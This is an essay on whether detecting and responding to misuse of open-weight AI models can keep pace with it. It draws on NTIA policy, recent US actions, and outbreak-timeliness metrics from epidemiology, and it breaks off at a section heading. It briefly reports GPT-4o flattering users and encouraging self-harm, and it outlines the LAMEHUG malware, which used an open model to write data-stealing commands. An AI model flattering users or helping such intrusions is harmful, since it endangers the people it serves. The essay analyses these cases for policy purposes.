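# Can Detection and Response Keep Pace with Misuse of Open AI Models?

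## Open model weights and the case for monitoring before restricting

A trained AI model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators is a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and a computer able to run it can use the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access, and others publish it. Models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter are called open-weight models. Some of them need specialised hardware, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), while others run on a personal device. In September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and GLM 5.3.

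No one can recall a model's weights once they are published. A government worried about misuse can restrict a model before release, based on tests and forecasts. Or it can follow a monitor-and-respond strategy, in which it allows release, watches for misuse, and acts once evidence of harm appears. Monitoring lets society keep the benefits of open models until it has a concrete reason to give some of them up. But it depends on people noticing misuse and responding effectively before the problem grows beyond what they can handle.

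### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on machines the developer controls, and every request passes through them. The developer can log requests, check who its customers are, block certain requests with a filter before they reach the model, and ban users who break the rules. It can also change the model overnight or withdraw it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, but restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and that model has over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that distributes models.

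*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a more drastic withdrawal in June 2026. The US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A single decision could cut off every user because the weights were on one company's servers. If the publisher of a downloaded model had received the same directive, every existing copy would have kept running.

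With a downloaded model, the filter is a separate piece of software that the user can leave out. Users can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Terms of use still exist, but the developer has no logs that would show a breach and no user account to close.

Some control remains after a model's weights are released, but it lies mostly with third parties. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes three places where an open model may run: the user's own hardware, a general-purpose cloud service, or a platform that specialises in hosting models. Developers see none of this activity by default, but the specialised platforms know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Distribution sites can also stop offering a file, though users can still pass copies to one another.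 A user with something to hide can avoid these third parties by running the model on their own hardware.

People monitoring open models therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists, among other signals, abuse of comparable hosted systems, which is a clue to what people are doing with downloaded ones. Such signals can reveal a type of misuse but not how much of it there is.

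### Three kinds of misuse

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm, as opposed to accidents and the model's own errors. Three examples show how widely the cases can vary.

One misuse is creating sexual images of real people without their consent. The offender needs an image model and some photographs of the victim, who may be a celebrity or a classmate. This kind of harm is already documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

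The second is computer intrusion. A model can write emails that trick people into giving up passwords, clone a voice for a fraudulent phone call, produce malicious software, or search programs for weaknesses and exploit them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reviewed these uses in 2024 in *Public Safety*, a chapter of its report on open models. It expected deceptive messages to be the most significant near-term risk, and thought foundation models might merely continue a long trend of attack tools becoming easier to get. It also recognized that open models could increase the scale of attacks until law enforcement could no longer respond effectively. Defenders can also use models to find and fix weaknesses.

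The third concern is that a model could guide someone without training through the design or production of a pathogen for use as a weapon. In 2024 NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with such tasks than information already on the internet. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, because producing a pathogen also takes expertise and laboratory equipment.

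*Public Safety* appeared a year before gpt-oss-120b, so its judgement does not take that model into account. In OpenAI's own tests, described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting. These scores do not show that the model could help someone carry out an attack, but troubleshooting is part of the expertise that NTIA had counted as a barrier.

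### The marginal-risk argument

The main argument for openness starts from the fact that all three harms are older than open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. If a fraudster can write equally convincing emails with a hosted chatbot, keeping an open model off the internet protects hardly anyone. But it does harm researchers who need to examine weights, hospitals that must not send patient data to an outside company, and small firms that would otherwise depend on a few suppliers.

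Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for assessing risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, describes its six steps. The example of a criminal group that locks hospitals' computers and demands a ransom makes the steps easier to follow.

1. Specify the threat: who the attackers are and what they would use the model for.
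2. Establish how much of this crime happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences, such as email filters and software updates, cope with it.
4. Look for evidence that open weights let the group do more than it could before.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Step five matters most for a monitoring strategy. If hospitals can close the new weakness within days, a real increase in risk may still be tolerable.

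When Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven common types of misuse in early 2024, they found that past studies had mostly not assessed marginal risk clearly. They thought the risk was low in some cases, and found too little research to judge it in others. A lack of good studies is not evidence of safety, and they did not present it as such, though people sometimes conflate the two findings. The survey also dates from the time of Meta's Llama 2, an open model far less capable than today's, and they expected the risk to change as capabilities and defences did.

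The choice of baseline can also hide growing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. If each new open model raises the risk of some harm by 5 percent over what was available the day before, the risk is about 63 percent higher after ten releases, though no single release looks alarming. An assessor who compares each model only with the one before it will approve all ten. Assessors can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a given year, but that requires monitoring the risk over time.

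### NTIA's recommendation of July 2024

The fullest official statement of the monitor-and-respond strategy came from the Commerce Department's NTIA. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the department for advice on models with widely available weights. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on July 30, 2024. In the chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency compared three options and chose to keep evaluating the field while building the capacity to respond, rather than restrict the availability of weights or accept and promote openness.

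Its main reason was that the evidence on marginal risk could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would stop researchers, regulators and companies from studying the technology, and so from gathering evidence that could settle the question. Waiting would keep the option of restricting later classes of models.

NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter with the details, divides the work into three steps.

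The government would first collect evidence. For each risk, it would track one or more indicators, which could be technical (what models can do) or social (how widely people use a system, or how easily they can obtain some physical material). It would set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible policy responses in advance. Audits of closed models would give an early indication of what open models may be able to do, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later.

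In the next step, evaluation, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability appears in closed models and when it appears in open ones.

The government would then act if a risk had crossed its threshold and substantially outweighed the benefits. Its strictest options would include forbidding the publication of a class of models or allowing only hosted access. NTIA wanted significant evidence before the government imposed such restrictions, and expected that other measures would often be most effective, such as controls on physical materials, better filters against deceptive email, or support for victims.

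NTIA acknowledged that the United States did not then have the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks from these models. Its recommendation was therefore largely to build that capacity. A government that left weights unrestricted without building it would have been following a different policy from the one NTIA recommended.

The main objection to the strategy also appears in NTIA's own report. The agency conceded that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restrictions might arise only after someone had developed or released models with the dangerous capability. It also held that restrictions on open models work best before a capability is released, because it may be impossible to remove afterwards. Evidence that a restriction was needed could therefore come too late for the restriction to do much.

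NTIA's solution was to monitor closed models and act on what they could do. This is a reasonable way to learn about capabilities. It is much less useful for predicting how much harm people will do with open models, because a hosted model's developer filters requests and bans abusers, and a downloaded model comes with no such supervision. A government that insists on evidence of actual harm will probably have to get it from open models after their release.

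*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It proposes that developers meet concrete, testable safety criteria before they publish weights, and that they hold back any model that cannot be released safely. This avoids the trap, but it is open to the marginal-risk objection. Tests before release measure what a model can do in a laboratory, and a model may fail them while adding little to what criminals already have. The disagreement is about which error is worse. A developer that wrongly holds back a harmless model delays its benefits but can still publish it later, whereas publishing a dangerous model cannot be undone. Advocates of monitoring therefore have to show that responders can limit the damage without changing or withdrawing the weights.

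### US policy since 2024

NTIA wrote its recommendation under a mandate in Biden's AI order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, according to Voxlogue's *Trump signs AI executive order creating frontier model framework and cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Both administrations have nonetheless been lenient towards open models. Biden's officials exempted them from an export regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Trump's officials have exempted them from their own main AI policy instrument.

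That instrument began with Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

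The order's test covers only computer intrusion, though its use of a threshold looks much like NTIA's second step. The framework that followed in August leaves open models out, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the text expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The public could not check these accounts in October because the framework was still unpublished. That month, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers among the uncertainties.

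Industry had pressed for this outcome. In July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories conceded "real and distinct risks", and that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories may not all have agreed, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

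The debate has since centred on China. According to the same New York Times report, the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. In September members of Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a broader law that would include a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). For open weights, that power would be of little use unless it was exercised before publication. It might also be challenged in court, because it remains unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, a question Vagle takes up in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

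By mid-November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to post on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews carried as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Until then, officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. A disclosure rule would give the government some information about how widely law-abiding firms use these models, but none about misuse.

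So the United States has kept the permissive half of NTIA's advice. The other half was a standing set of indicators, thresholds and prepared responses for open models, and neither the June order nor the press accounts of the framework include an equivalent. The closest measure is a clearinghouse that the order told the Treasury to form with industry to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. It adds to the capacity to respond, whichever model an attacker has used.

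### Why compare misuse with disease

A government facing misuse of an open model is in a similar position to a health authority facing a new infection. The health authority cannot recall the pathogen or watch every contact between people. It learns of the outbreak when someone falls ill and sees a doctor who recognises and reports the illness. By then the patient may have infected others. Epidemiologists have long had to judge when such late detection is good enough, and their measures for this also apply to misuse.

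Detection lag is the time between when a kind of misuse first occurs and when someone able to report it recognizes it. If pupils start making fake nude images of classmates in March and a teacher first realizes this in May, the detection lag is two months. The teacher still has to notify a responsible body, such as the police or the company hosting the images. Response lag is the time from that notification until effective countermeasures are complete. The total lag is the sum of the detection lag, the time taken to notify, and the response lag.

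The reproduction number is the average number of new cases that one case causes. A case of misuse can cause others when the offender shares an altered model or a set of instructions, or when people hear about the misuse and imitate it. An outbreak grows while the reproduction number is above one, but it will end if responders can keep the number below one, even if they do not prevent every case.

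Response capacity is the number of incidents that responders can handle in a given time. Suppose that each case of some misuse leads to two more a week later, and that the responsible team can handle 20 cases a week. If the team starts responding four weeks after the first case, it faces 16 new cases that week, which it can handle. If it starts after eight weeks, it faces 256, more than twelve times its weekly capacity, and the cases it cannot reach go on producing new ones.

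The comparison has limits. Offenders read the news and change their methods deliberately, whereas a virus changes only by random mutation. Many offenders may also act independently after downloading the same file, in which case the number of cases depends more on how many people are interested than on how many cases came before. With a biological weapon, the first case could be catastrophic. But where misuse does spread from one offender to the next, the comparison replaces a vague hope that somebody will notice in time with quantities that researchers can try to measure, starting with the lags.

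## Measuring the time from first misuse to response

Health authorities have a standard way of measuring these lags, the 7-1-7 target. A country meets the target if it detects an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notifies the responsible authority within another day, and completes a set of early response actions within another seven. Resolve to Save Lives, a public health non-profit, developed the target. The World Health Organization (WHO) made it an indicator in its work programme for 2025–2028, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

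### The dates behind 7-1-7

The target is useful only if officials in different places date the milestones the same way. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) gives the definitions.

The date of emergence depends on the kind of event. For a disease not normally present, it is the day the first patient, or the first one linked to the outbreak, developed symptoms. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above their usual level by an amount officials had fixed in advance. For any other event, such as a chemical poisoning, it is the day the event first met the country's reporting criteria.

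Detection is the day when anyone first records the event, in any system. Notification is the day when someone first reports it to a public health authority responsible for acting on it. The response is complete on the day when officials have finished the last of seven actions, leaving out any that do not apply:

1. Start an investigation or send out a team.
2. Analyse how many people are ill, how severely and why, and make a first risk assessment.
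3. Confirm the cause in a laboratory.
4. Start appropriate treatment and infection control in health facilities.
5. Start countermeasures in the affected communities.
6. Start informing and involving the public.
7. Set up a way to coordinate the work.

Four of these actions count as complete once the work has started, so a country can meet the target while the outbreak continues. Uganda did this in May 2026, when Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, arrived from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uganda completed its last early action on May 16, two days after notification. Uganda kept confirming cases, most of them imported, and had 20 by July 8.

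Resolve to Save Lives based the numbers in the target on past performance. In data on 296 African outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, the median time was eight days to detection and three to notification. The organization compared these times with the incubation periods of epidemic diseases and chose targets that seemed ambitious but achievable. Nobody calculated that 15 days is fast enough to stop any particular epidemic, and the Alliance recommends the target only for infectious diseases. The milestones can therefore be useful for AI misuse even if the deadlines are wrong for it.

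### How often countries meet the target

Bochner and colleagues worked with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to reconstruct the dates of 41 events between 2018 and 2022. Officials met the time target for detection in 54 percent of the events, for notification in 71 percent and for response in 49 percent. They met all three targets in only 11 events, or 27 percent. Detection took a median of six days, notification less than one and response eight, but the slowest detection took 157 days and the slowest response took 72.

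Officials took their first action within a day of notification in 80 percent of the events, and the delays came in completing the remaining actions. Foodborne and waterborne outbreaks took a median of one day to detect but 17 days to respond to, and none of them met the full target.

The officials also said that the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The most common obstacle to notification was that whoever had detected the event did not tell the relevant authority. Responders most often lacked money or other resources that they could use quickly. In Nigeria, a fund for outbreak investigations cut the median response time from six days to two.

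These figures do not describe outbreaks in general, because the countries chose which events to include and assessed themselves. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) avoided the selection problem by including all 1,435 infectious disease events that met Thailand's criteria for a health threat between January 2024 and June 2025. Thai officials detected 85 percent of these events on time, notified 73 percent on time and completed the response to 83 percent on time. The median times were under a day each for detection and notification, and two days for response. But two thirds of the events involved a single patient, so comparing these results directly with those from the five countries would be misleading.

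Only half of the Thai events met all three targets, although the individual targets were met in 85%, 73% and 83% of events. This is roughly what one would expect if failures at the three steps were independent, since 0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 is about 0.52.

Even that half is uncertain. Officials had every date for only 827 events, of which 410 met the targets. The other 608 events lacked at least one date, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 percent, if all of them missed a target, to 71 percent, if all of them met the targets.

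Thai law requires health workers to report 13 especially dangerous diseases within three hours and officials to investigate within twelve. Among dangerous and emerging diseases, officials detected only 71 percent of events on time, but they reported 90 percent on time and completed the response to 99 percent on time. A legal deadline can speed up the work only after someone has recognized the disease, and the most common obstacle in Thailand was patients' delay in seeking care.

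Other countries have had similar overall results. Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues found in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (2026) that 43 percent of 134 events in Liberia met the full target. In Cambodia, 48 percent of 58 events met it, and detection was the weakest step, according to Mom, Seng and colleagues' *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (2026).

### Does faster detection mean fewer cases?

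Resolve to Save Lives and its partners tested this on 84 outbreaks in Uganda between 2017 and 2022. *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025) reports that slower detection was associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks. Slower notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths, probably because officials report large or severe outbreaks sooner. The time to the first response had no significant association with the outcome.

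The notification result shows how hard it is to infer cause and effect from such data. Severe outbreaks may be easier to detect, in which case early detection helps more than the data suggest. But districts with weak health services may both detect outbreaks late and provide poor treatment, which would make late detection look more harmful than it is.

The third result concerns the first action, which may be no more than sending out a team, so it does not mean that responders can take their time. *Timing of outbreak-triggered unit-wide screening and COVID-19 outbreak size* measured the delay before a more specific step, testing everyone in the affected unit of a care facility. Across 707 outbreaks in Okinawa, Japan, outbreak size was 1.44 times as large when staff waited three days or more as when they tested on the same day. Waiting one or two days made no clear difference.

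Early detection also has limits. *Association between delayed outbreak identification and SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality* simulates what would have happened in care homes in Ontario, Canada, in 2020 if staff had identified every outbreak early. Of the homes' 7,698 cases, an estimated 5,455 would still have occurred, a reduction of 29 percent. Deaths would have fallen by 31 percent.

### When does the clock start for an open model?

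With an open-weight model, emergence could mean the release of the weights, the first misuse or the first harm. Suppose a developer publishes a voice-cloning model on March 1. Fraudsters first use it to imitate someone on May 1, the first victim sends them money on May 20, and a bank recognises the new kind of fraud on June 3. The detection lag is 94 days measured from release, 33 from first misuse and 14 from first harm.

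The release date is the easiest to find, but a lag measured from release depends heavily on how long offenders took to start misusing the model. If nobody misused it for a year, the lag would be at least a year even if a bank recognised the first fraudulent call at once. The time from release to first misuse is worth recording separately, as the time defenders had to prepare.

First harm is also fairly easy to date, because there is a victim. But measuring from first harm leaves out the period when offenders were practising, sharing instructions or trying and failing, and when responders might have stopped them with little effort. For a biological weapon, that period could be most of the time responders have to act.

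First misuse is the closest equivalent of a first patient's symptoms. Once it happens, the method can spread from one offender to another, so it is the right starting point for measuring detection lag. But investigators can usually establish its date only in retrospect, if at all.

Some misuse has no meaningful first case. Criminals were sending fraudulent emails long before open models existed, so the first one written with an open model would be of little interest. The rule for diseases that are always present works better here. Officials would decide in advance how large an increase over the usual level matters, and measure response time from when the increase reaches that size. This fits NTIA's proposal to set thresholds for indicators, but it requires knowing the usual level.

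The Bundibugyo outbreak shows how much the choice of starting point can change the result. In the Congo, a laboratory first detected the virus on May 14, 2026. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) calculates the delay as 20 days from the first known symptoms, nine from the first signal in the community and six from the official alert. Uganda counted from May 8, when the first confirmed case crossed the border, which gave a detection lag of six days and met the target.

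Uganda's choice is a fair way to judge its own health service, which could not examine patients in another country, but a poor guide to how far the disease had already spread. A police force that starts the clock at the first case in its own district would have the same problem, since offenders elsewhere may have been using and improving the same model for months.

### Whom to notify, and when the response is complete

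The definition of notification requires an authority responsible for action, but no single authority is responsible for AI misuse. A report of a computer intrusion may go to a national computer emergency response team, a government unit that helps organisations deal with attacks. A report of fake sexual images of a pupil may go to the school, the police or the site that hosts them. A report to the model's developer counts as notification only if the developer can act on it, and developers often can't when the model has been downloaded. An entry in a public database of AI incidents can mark detection but not notification, because the people who run the database have no power to stop the misuse.

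Some detected events already fail to reach health authorities, even though the role of those authorities is comparatively clear. A teacher who discovers fake images may not know whether to call the police, the hosting site or a lawyer. Governments could shorten the delay in reporting by deciding, before any incident occurs, which body receives reports about which kind of misuse.

Most of the seven response actions can be adapted easily to AI misuse. Responders would investigate, estimate the number of victims and the severity, and, in place of laboratory confirmation, identify the model the offenders used. They would also help the victims, act against the tool or the people using it, warn others who may be at risk, and agree on who coordinates.

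Completing these steps would not mean that the countermeasures worked. Response lag, as defined here, runs until effective countermeasures are complete, which is a stricter standard than 7-1-7. A site that deletes a model altered to produce abusive images has finished its own task, but the response is incomplete if users keep sharing copies and new victims appear at the same rate. Responders should therefore choose a measurable result in advance for each type of misuse, such as a fall in new victims to a stated level. Otherwise they could declare the response complete once they had finished their tasks, even if the harm had not fallen.

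An analyst can calculate every lag from four dates: the first misuse (t₀), its detection (t₁), the notification (t₂) and the completion of effective countermeasures (t₃). The total lag requires only t₀ and t₃, but the analyst also needs t₁ and t₂ to tell how long each stage took.

### LAMEHUG, July 2025

One well-documented case shows how many of these dates outsiders can find. LAMEHUG is malicious software that attackers emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, the software used the model to write Windows commands for collecting system information and documents, ran them on the victim's computer, and sent the results to the attackers. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, linked the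 attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that CERT-UA found the LameHug malware after receiving reports of suspicious emails on July 10, 2025. CERT-UA published its findings on July 17, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025).

| Milestone | Date |
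|---|---|
| Alibaba releases the model's weights | November 2024 |
| Attackers first use the model in LAMEHUG (t₀) | Not public |
| Attackers first steal documents with it | Not public |
| A recipient first finds an email suspicious | Not public; July 10, 2025 at the latest |
| CERT-UA receives reports of the emails | July 10, 2025 |
| CERT-UA recognises that the software uses an AI model (t₁) | Not public; between July 10 and 17 |
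| CERT-UA publishes its findings | July 17, 2025 |
| Someone notifies Hugging Face, which ran the model | Not public |
| Hugging Face cuts off the attackers' access | Not public, if it happened |
| Victims finish removing the software | Not public |
| Effective countermeasures are complete (t₃) | Not public |

The order of events does not quite fit the scheme, because CERT-UA, the responsible authority, heard of the attack before anyone had recognised the new kind of misuse. The people who wrote to it were reporting suspicious emails and may not have known that an AI model was involved. If CERT-UA was the first to recognise the misuse, the notification time was zero, because it was also responsible for acting on it.

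Only the week from the first reports to the published findings has public dates for both its start and end. Publishing the findings warned other organisations, which is one of the seven actions, but did not by itself stop the software from working, so the week should not be read as a response within seven days.

The detection lag is unknown, and it is easy to miscalculate by starting from the wrong date. The AI Incident Database's *APT28* page dates the incident to July 10, the day the reports arrived. An analyst who counted from that date would get a lag of a week at most, even if the attackers had been using the software since the spring. Starting from the model's release would give about eight months, but LAMEHUG may not have existed for much of that time.

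The first misuse and the response should have been relatively easy to date in this case. The attackers used the model by sending requests to Hugging Face's service, so the company may have records of the first request and of any action it took. If the attackers had run a downloaded copy on their own server, only they would have controlled any records of its use.

### Events that never appear in the figures

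All the lags above come from detected events. If offenders run ten fraud campaigns and investigators find four of them, each after five days, the recorded median detection lag is five days. But more than half of the campaigns remain undetected, so the median for all ten cannot be calculated yet.

Health data have this flaw too. In *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026) found a median of four days to detection for 83 African outbreaks in 2024, but note that their data omit outbreaks countries did not report. Slow events can also drop out after detection. Jetoh and colleagues left out four of Liberia's 138 events, mainly because their laboratory work was severely delayed. Individual cases also go missing. Akem and Oben cite early modelling by Imperial College London, which suggested that 400 to 800 people in the Congo might have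 caught Bundibugyo virus by May 17, two days after the government declared the outbreak.

Better investigation can make detection look slower. Uganda confirmed an outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola, on September 20, 2022. Investigators then traced the first symptoms back to August 8, as *The geography of waiting* recounts, so the virus had been spreading for about six weeks before it was confirmed. If they had not looked, the recorded lag would have been shorter. An agency that wants to report fast detection therefore has an incentive not to search hard for the first case.

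Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases they are missing by comparing two independent sources. Suppose the police know of 60 victims of fake sexual images in a region, a helpline knows of 50, and 15 victims are on both lists. The helpline knows of a quarter of the victims known to the police. If it also knows of a quarter of all victims, there are about 200 in total, and the two sources together know of 95. The method fails if the sources are not independent. When the same victims tend to contact both, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out victims who do not know that the images exist, because they will contact neither.

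### Reports that arrive late

Recent incidents pose a separate problem because some reports about them have not yet arrived. Suppose the number of incidents doubles every month, from 100 in October to 200 in November and 400 in December, and that 40 percent of reports arrive in the month of the incident, 30 percent the next month and 30 percent the month after. At the end of December, an analyst has all 100 reports for October, but only 140 for November and 160 for December. The number of reports therefore rises by 60 percent from October to December, although the number of incidents quadruples.

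The measured lags for recent incidents are also too short, because incidents that take longer to report are not yet on record. At the end of December, for example, every December incident on record took less than a month to report. Detection can therefore seem to be getting faster when its speed has not changed.

Missing data may exaggerate how much faster the 296 African outbreaks ended over time. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports that the median time from the start of an outbreak to its end fell from 131 days in 2017 to 67 in 2018 and 45 in 2019. A long outbreak that began late in 2019 may not have had an end date when the researchers collected their data, which would leave mostly short ones in that year's figure. Using statistical models, the researchers confirmed the improvement only through 2018. They confirmed an improvement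 in detection time over the whole period, but detection delays are much shorter, so late data matter less.

Epidemiologists correct recent counts with a method called nowcasting. They use older events, for which the reports are complete, to estimate what share of reports normally arrives by a given time, and then scale up the latest count. In the example above, an analyst who knows that 40 percent of reports arrive in the first month divides the 160 December reports by 0.4 and gets the true figure of 400. The correction works only while reporting habits stay the same. If newspapers start covering the subject in December and victims report sooner, the analyst will overestimate the number of new incidents. AI incident databases are especially prone to this error because they depend heavily on news coverage.

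## When early detection stops an epidemic or a computer worm

A country can meet the 7-1-7 target and still lose control of an outbreak, because the target is the same for every disease, however fast it spreads. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) studied which other diseases could be stopped by the two measures used against SARS in 2003: isolating people with symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. SARS, a new respiratory disease, had killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it. The condition Fraser and colleagues found should hold for anything that spreads from case to case and becomes recognisable at some point, which may include some misuse of open models.

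### The condition for control

Three quantities describe the disease. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. The generation time, Tg, is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. The hidden share, θ, is the proportion of infections caused by people who have no symptoms at the time, whether or not they develop them later.

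Suppose responders isolate a fraction ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, and isolated patients infect nobody else. The new reproduction number follows in four steps.

1. Without any intervention, one case causes R0 new cases on average.
2. Of these, θR0 come from people without symptoms, and isolation cannot prevent them.
3. The other (1 − θ)R0 come from people with symptoms. Isolation prevents a fraction ε of them, or ε(1 − θ)R0.
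4. Subtracting the prevented cases gives R = R0 − ε(1 − θ)R0, or

R = R0[1 − ε(1 − θ)]

The outbreak shrinks if R is below one. With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and the formula reduces to R = θR0, so control is possible only if θ is below 1/R0, meaning that the average patient infects fewer than one person before symptoms appear. If patients infect more than that, better isolation will not end the outbreak.

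Suppose a disease has an R0 of 3 and responders isolate 90 percent of patients with symptoms. If a tenth of the spread is hidden, R = 3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.57. A hundred cases lead to 57, then 32, then 19, and the outbreak dies out. If half of the spread is hidden, R = 3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.65, and a hundred cases lead to 165, then 272, then 449. Even isolating every patient with symptoms would only bring R down to 1.5, so the outbreak would keep growing.

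The formula describes the early stage of an outbreak, when almost everyone can still catch the disease. It also assumes that people mix at random, which they don't.

### How delay raises the hidden share

In practice, patients wait before they see a doctor, and doctors wait for test results. Isolating a patient can't prevent the infections that patient caused during these delays or before symptoms appeared. Fraser and colleagues therefore count both kinds of infection in θ, which becomes the share of spread that happens before isolation.

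Their exact definition shows why delay can only make matters worse. Let β(τ) be a person's infectiousness at time τ after infection, and S(τ) the probability that the person has no symptoms yet. Then

θ = ∫β(τ)S(τ)dτ ÷ ∫β(τ)dτ

where the second integral is R0. To allow for delay, one replaces S(τ) with the probability that responders have not yet isolated the person. If they isolate people only after symptoms appear, this probability is never smaller than S(τ), so θ rises or stays the same.

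Suppose that patients spread the disease evenly over ten days and develop symptoms at the end of the first day. With R0 at 3 and ε at 0.9, isolating patients as soon as symptoms appear gives the R of 0.57 calculated above. A one-day delay raises θ to 0.2 and R to 0.84. A two-day delay raises θ to 0.3 and R to 1.11, so the outbreak grows. If the same disease ran ten times more slowly, a two-day delay would raise θ only to 0.12 and R to 0.62. The effect of a delay therefore depends on its length relative to the generation time.

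Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021), in *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, give realistic figures for COVID-19. In their model, about 45 percent of the spread happens before symptoms, and about 75 percent before diagnosis two days later. If social distancing has lowered the reproduction number to 1.5, the limit on θ is 67 percent, so isolating everyone at the first symptoms would end the epidemic, but isolating them two days later would not. At a reproduction number of 2.5, the limit is 40 percent, and even isolating everyone at the first symptoms would not end the epidemic.

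Getting patients to hospital much sooner can still fail to stop an epidemic. Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020), in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, studied 212 early patients, most of them in China. In January 2020 the average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days to about two. If R0 was 2, this improvement would have brought R below one only if less than 27 percent of the spread was hidden at the start. If R0 was 3, the hidden share had to be under 3 percent.

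They also warn against misreading a rise in θ during an outbreak. Suppose 10 of every 100 infections come from people without symptoms. If responders halve the time during which patients with symptoms can infect others, they prevent 45 of the other 90 infections. The 10 infections from people without symptoms are now 18 percent of the remaining 55, although their number has not changed. The formula uses the values of R0 and θ from before the countermeasures, so an analyst who combined the original R0 with the later θ would be too pessimistic.

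### SARS, smallpox, influenza and HIV

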